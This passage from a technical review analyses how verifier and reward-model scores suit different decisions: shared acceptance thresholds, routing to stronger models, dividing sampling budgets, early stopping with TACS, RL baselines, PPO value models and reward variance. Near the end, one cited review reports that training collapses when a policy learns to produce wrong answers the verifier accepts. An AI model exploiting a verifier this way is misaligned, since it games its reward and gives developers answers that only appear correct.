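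Part of the difference may come from the threshold. For a verifier that writes critiques, a score of 0.20 means a fifth of them approved the solution, but a process reward model's score can't be read that way, and Math-Shepherd's scores may rarely fall that low. Yang and colleagues also varied the threshold, and at equal accuracy the verifier trained with reinforcement learning still had a higher honesty score than Skywork. With a seven-billion-parameter solver, the gains from abstaining were smaller: 5.8 points for the fine-tuned model and 5.3 after reinforcement learning.

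### One acceptance threshold for all problems

Rejection sampling returns the first candidate whose score passes a threshold. If every problem uses the same threshold, the verifier must separate right from wrong candidates within each problem and also put its scores on a common scale across problems. In this example, the verifier ranks each problem's candidates perfectly, and the threshold is 0.5.

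| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Score of a correct candidate | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Score of an incorrect candidate | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Four sampled candidates | four incorrect | three correct, one incorrect |
| Accepted | all four | none |

All four samples from problem 1 are wrong 66% of the time, and the verifier accepts them anyway. It would also accept a correct candidate, but the system returns the first candidate it draws, so its accuracy stays at 10%. On problem 2, the system rejects every answer, although most are right. Raising the threshold above 0.7 would fix problem 1 but still leave problem 2 unanswered. By contrast, best-of-4 picks a correct candidate on either problem whenever the sample contains one.

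Verifier A fails for the opposite reason. It accepts either all or none of the candidate solutions to a problem, so sampling more of them never improves accuracy on that problem.

Dorner and colleagues give the accuracy and cost of this method on one problem. If the threshold accepts a fraction T of the correct candidates and F of the incorrect ones, and the solve rate is p, then

accuracy = Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p)) and average number of samples = 1 / (Tp + F(1 − p)).

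A shared threshold can give very different results on two problems with identical ROC curves, because it can fall at a different point on each curve. In the next table, Verifier B scores candidate solutions to three problems, each with a solve rate of 0.5. Its scores are one standard deviation too high on the first problem and one standard deviation too low on the third.

| Shift in scores | Correct candidates accepted | Incorrect candidates accepted | Accuracy | Average samples |
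|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 77% | 50% | 61% | 1.6 |
| 0 | 40% | 16% | 71% | 3.6 |
| −1 | 10% | 2% | 82% | 15.8 |

AUROC is 0.70 on each problem. On whole benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues limited each problem to 25 samples and counted a missing answer as wrong. With that limit, the third problem would end without an answer about 20% of the time, and its accuracy would fall to 66%. The useful measurements are therefore T and F on each problem, at the shared threshold the system will use.

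### Routing to a stronger model

A router decides which problems to send to a more expensive model. The benefit of sending a problem is the difference between the two models' solve rates, so a router's score should be measured by how well it ranks problems by that difference. Ranking them by the cheaper model's solve rate can select the wrong problem. Suppose the cheaper model solves three problems 90%, 40% and 5% of the time, and the more expensive one solves them 95%, 90% and 5% of the time. A score that ranks the problems perfectly by difficulty would select the third, which gains nothing, although sending the second would gain 50 percentage points.

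Estimating both solve rates is hard because difficulty depends on the model. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, asked Gemini and Claude to judge the difficulty of 128 problems from their text. The judgments' rank correlation with actual solve rates was 0.77–0.81 for Llama-3-70B, but 0.36–0.40 for the much weaker Pythia models. Showing the judge 20 problems that a Pythia model had solved or failed barely helped.

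### Dividing a sampling budget

Developers often spread a fixed number of attempts over many problems. If any correct attempt counts as success, a problem with solve rate p is solved within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. One more attempt adds

p(1 − p)ᵏ.

After 16 attempts, one more raises the chance of solving a problem by 0.019 if its solve rate is 0.1, by 0.001 if its solve rate is 0.001, and by almost nothing if its solve rate is 0.5. After k attempts, the gain is largest for a problem with a solve rate of 1/(k + 1), which is about 0.06 here. It is therefore best to spend most attempts on problems of intermediate difficulty and few on those with almost no chance of being solved within the budget.

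Many published methods instead give the hardest problems the most attempts. Bae surveyed 221 papers on dividing compute, with help from language models, and found at least 13 that meet a strict definition of this approach. The best of these rules gives each problem enough attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, up to a limit. A problem with a solve rate of 0.5 needs five attempts, and one with a solve rate of 0.01 needs 299. Bae tested the rule on stored samples with an average of 16 attempts per problem, and compared its gain over an equal division with the largest possible gain.

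| Problems and model | Mean solve rate | Largest possible gain (percentage points) | Share captured by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 0.013 | 8.4 | 0% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 0.074 | 6.0 | 2% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 0.093 | 7.4 | 13% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 0.268 | 6.3 | 50% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 0.479 | 7.6 | 74% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 0.768 | 1.9 | 93% |

The rule used the true solve rates, so it ranked the problems perfectly, but it captured almost nothing on the hardest sets. The developer therefore needs estimates of the solve rates, not just a ranking by difficulty, because the best number of attempts rises and then falls as p increases. When Bae estimated the rates from a similar model's past attempts and applied the formula above, the Pythia models gained 3.3 to 6.6 points on MATH.

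The decision changes if a checker can confirm success, because the developer can then stop working on solved problems. Without information about individual problems, no method Bae tried beat taking the unsolved problems in turn by more than 0.3 points. Thompson sampling draws a plausible solve rate for each problem and attempts the problem with the highest draw. With a related model's past solve rates, it raised the share of MATH problems that Pythia-1.4B solved from 14% to 27%.

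The gain depended on how well the past rates ranked the problems. For Pythia-1.4B, it fell from 12 points at a rank correlation of 0.93 to 4 points at 0.67, and reached zero between 0.3 and 0.4. On an easier set, where taking turns already solved 91% of problems, the same method lost 4 points despite a correlation of 0.77, because it withheld attempts from the few hard problems remaining.

A checker that accepts wrong answers can also remove the gain. If it accepts 5% of them, a problem the model cannot solve has a 56% chance of leaving the pool with a wrong answer within 16 attempts. At the 5% rate, the gains on four hard sets fell from 3–12 points to at most 0.6.

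Learned verifiers often do worse than that on hard problems. Bae examined stored reward-model scores for Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to problems that it solves less than 20% of the time. On GPQA, the AUROCs of nine reward models ranged from 0.44 to 0.52. On MATH-500, a Qwen process reward model had the highest AUROC, 0.76, and the next highest was 0.60.

Restricting the test to hard problems removes much, but not all, of the variation in difficulty. If solve rates were uniform between 0 and 0.2, a predictor that uses only the problem could still reach a pooled AUROC of 0.69, and it could do better if most rates were near zero. So even the 0.76 does not prove that the verifier ranks answers well within problems.

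Acceptance rates are more directly informative. On problems with solve rates below 30%, Bae set the Qwen model's threshold so that the model accepted 5% of wrong solutions. At that threshold, it accepted 54% of correct solutions on MATH-500 but only 3% on GPQA.

### Stopping early, and a system that uses both comparisons

A rule that stops sampling when enough scores pass a threshold also compares scores across problems. Zhou and colleagues combine such a rule with weighted voting in Target-Aligned Certainty Scaling (TACS). TACS uses early certainty, which reflects difficulty, and late certainty, which reflects correctness, for different decisions.

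TACS averages the logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens of each response. It keeps sampling until 32 responses have averages above a threshold or it has sampled 256 responses in total. The threshold is the same for all problems but differs by model, from 10.0 for GPT-OSS-20B to 19.0 for Qwen3-8B. Zhou and colleagues chose these values using a separate mathematics competition.

TACS then ranks a problem's responses by their average logit gap over the final 500 tokens and weights each response's vote by its rank, so with 40 responses, the least certain gets one vote and the most certain gets 40. The results are averages over five models and three benchmarks.

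| Number of responses | Voting | Accuracy | Token cost relative to 256 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | majority | 78.71% | 1 |
| 256 | weighted by late certainty | 79.71% | 1 |
| set by early certainty | majority | 78.44% | 0.176 |
| set by early certainty (TACS) | weighted by late certainty | 79.54% | 0.176 |
| 32 | majority | 78.27% | 0.125 |

All the token savings come from the early rule, which lowers accuracy by 0.17 to 0.27 points in these comparisons. The late weights raise accuracy by about a point without using more tokens, but the gain varies by model. With early stopping, it was 2.6 points for Gemma 4-E4B, 0.5 for GPT-OSS-20B and zero for Gemma4-26B.

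The last row suggests that most of the saving requires no information about difficulty. Sampling a fixed 32 responses per problem used even less compute than TACS and came within 0.2 points of the early rule when both used majority voting. Zhou and colleagues do not report late-weighted voting over 32 responses, which would show how much the early rule contributes to the 79.54%.

TACS also draws many of its samples on problems where they may not help. About 13% of its runs with the two Gemma models reached the limit of 256 responses, and those runs produced nearly half of all the responses it sampled from those models. If the most common answer to such a problem is wrong, sampling more responses only makes that answer more certain to win the vote.

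TACS did better than the other adaptive methods compared. Two of these, which stop sampling when answers agree, had accuracies of 78.65% and 78.66% with relative compute of 0.363 and 0.419. All these figures come from replaying stored responses, and the two AIME benchmarks, with 30 problems each, make up two-thirds of the average. If one model's answer to one AIME problem changes between right and wrong, the average shifts by 0.22 points, so TACS's 0.83-point lead over majority voting with 256 responses equals about four such changes.

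### Baselines and rewards in reinforcement learning

Policy-gradient training adjusts a model (the policy) so that solutions with high rewards become more likely. For a solution y to problem x with reward r, the update is proportional to

(r − b) ∇ ln π(y|x),

where π(y|x) is the probability of the solution, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters and b is a baseline. The difference r − b is the advantage. The probabilities of all solutions add up to 1, so the term with b averages to zero whenever b depends only on the problem. Such a baseline leaves the average update unchanged but can make individual updates less noisy.

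A baseline needs to predict each problem's difficulty. If the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, and solve rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average squared advantage is 1/2 without a baseline, 1/4 with a constant baseline of 0.5, and 1/6 when the baseline is each problem's solve rate. A baseline should be judged by squared error, which requires the right values as well as the right order.

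Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the mean reward for a group of solutions to the same problem from each solution's reward. If the reward depends only on the problem, as Verifier A's does, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes differences of scale, so two solutions with scores of 0.901 and 0.899 get practically the same advantages as two with scores of 0.9 and 0.1. If a verifier scored mostly by difficulty, with small random differences between solutions, those differences would therefore affect training as much as large differences in score.

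Turning scores into pass-or-fail rewards brings back the shared-threshold problem. In the example with two problems, every solution to the first would earn 1 and every solution to the second would earn 0, so all the centred rewards would be zero. Using the raw scores would reward the correct solutions to both problems.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), scores individual steps using a value model that predicts the chance of success. A step's advantage is the prediction after the step minus the prediction before it. The value model therefore has to compare different continuations of the same solution, which is a much finer distinction than telling an easy problem from a hard one.

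Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested in *VinePPO* whether value models could pick the best next step from a given point in a solution. Their value models were well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70–90% of the variance in outcomes. For a seven-billion-parameter model on MATH, they sampled five possible next steps from the same point and estimated the true value of each from 256 completions. The value model picked the best step at close to the chance rate for most of training.

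Explained variance is a pooled measure, so like pooled AUROC it rewards predicting which problems are hard. A predictor that uses only each problem's solve rate p explains a share Var(p)/(p̄(1 − p̄)) of the variance in outcomes, where p̄ is the mean solve rate. That share was about 0.75 for the DeepSeek-R1 solutions discussed earlier. Value models also use partial solutions, so difficulty need not account for all of the 70–90%, but high explained variance doesn't show that they can rank steps.

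Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the value model with the average result of nine fresh completions from each step, which identified the best step far more reliably. Training matched PPO's best accuracy with 2.8 to 9 times fewer updates and, despite the extra sampling, did so 1.5 to 3 times faster. GRPO instead avoids the difficulty by giving every token of a solution the same advantage.

### Selection accuracy and training

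Verifiers that select equally well can train models of different quality. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain one reason in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy on pairs of responses to one prompt depends only on their order, but the size of a policy-gradient update also depends on how far apart the rewards are. They prove that when the rewards within each prompt have low variance, the model improves slowly even if the ranking is perfect.

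They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on general chat prompts, with a strong reward model standing in for human preferences. One reward kept the strong reward model's ranking but compressed its scores, so it had perfect accuracy and a within-prompt variance of 0.11. It improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models, including one with an accuracy of 66% and a variance of 0.63. Across all the rewards tested, the correlation with true improvement after one pass through the data was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

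Accuracy still matters in longer runs, where an inaccurate reward eventually stops helping or does harm. The experiment used the training method RLOO, which subtracts a group average from the reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which would partly cancel differences in scale. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

Verifier accuracy is also only loosely connected to training results when verifiers supply correctness rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such rewards, cites a far more accurate verifier that added only 0.8 points when used as a reward, and a less accurate checklist judge that trained better models than specialised reward models did. The review concludes that the harm from an error depends mainly on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. Random errors mostly delay learning,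 but training stagnates or collapses when the policy can learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The evidence for this is strong only in a narrow set of settings.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of programs that compare answers with a reference, found that verifiers with similar overall error rates can fail in opposite ways. AUROC on a fixed set of solutions can also miss failures, because training changes which solutions the policy writes. A developer who uses a verifier as a reward should therefore re-evaluate it on fresh samples during training.

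### Measures for each decision

The table includes choosing among candidates for comparison.

| Decision | What the system compares | Fitting measure |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of several candidates | candidates to the same problem | within-problem AUROC; with many candidates, also accuracy among the highest scores |
| Weight votes | candidates to the same problem | within-problem AUROC, then the accuracy of the vote |
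| Abstain | chosen answers to different problems | AUROC over chosen answers; calibration if errors have a known cost |
| Accept the first candidate above a shared threshold | each candidate with a fixed score | true and false positive rates on each problem at that threshold |
| Route to a stronger model | the gain in solve rate on different problems | ranking of problems by that gain |
| Divide a budget in advance | the value of one more attempt on different problems | accuracy of the estimated solve rates |
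| Choose the next problem when a checker confirms success | unsolved problems | rank correlation with solve rates, and the checker's false positive rate |
| Stop sampling early | scores so far with a fixed threshold | C-index, then accuracy at equal token cost |
| Subtract a baseline from the reward | expected rewards on different problems | squared error |
| Credit individual steps | alternative next steps from the same point | accuracy in ranking those steps |
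| Reward solutions, centred within a group | solutions to the same problem | within-problem AUROC and score variance, on the current policy's solutions |
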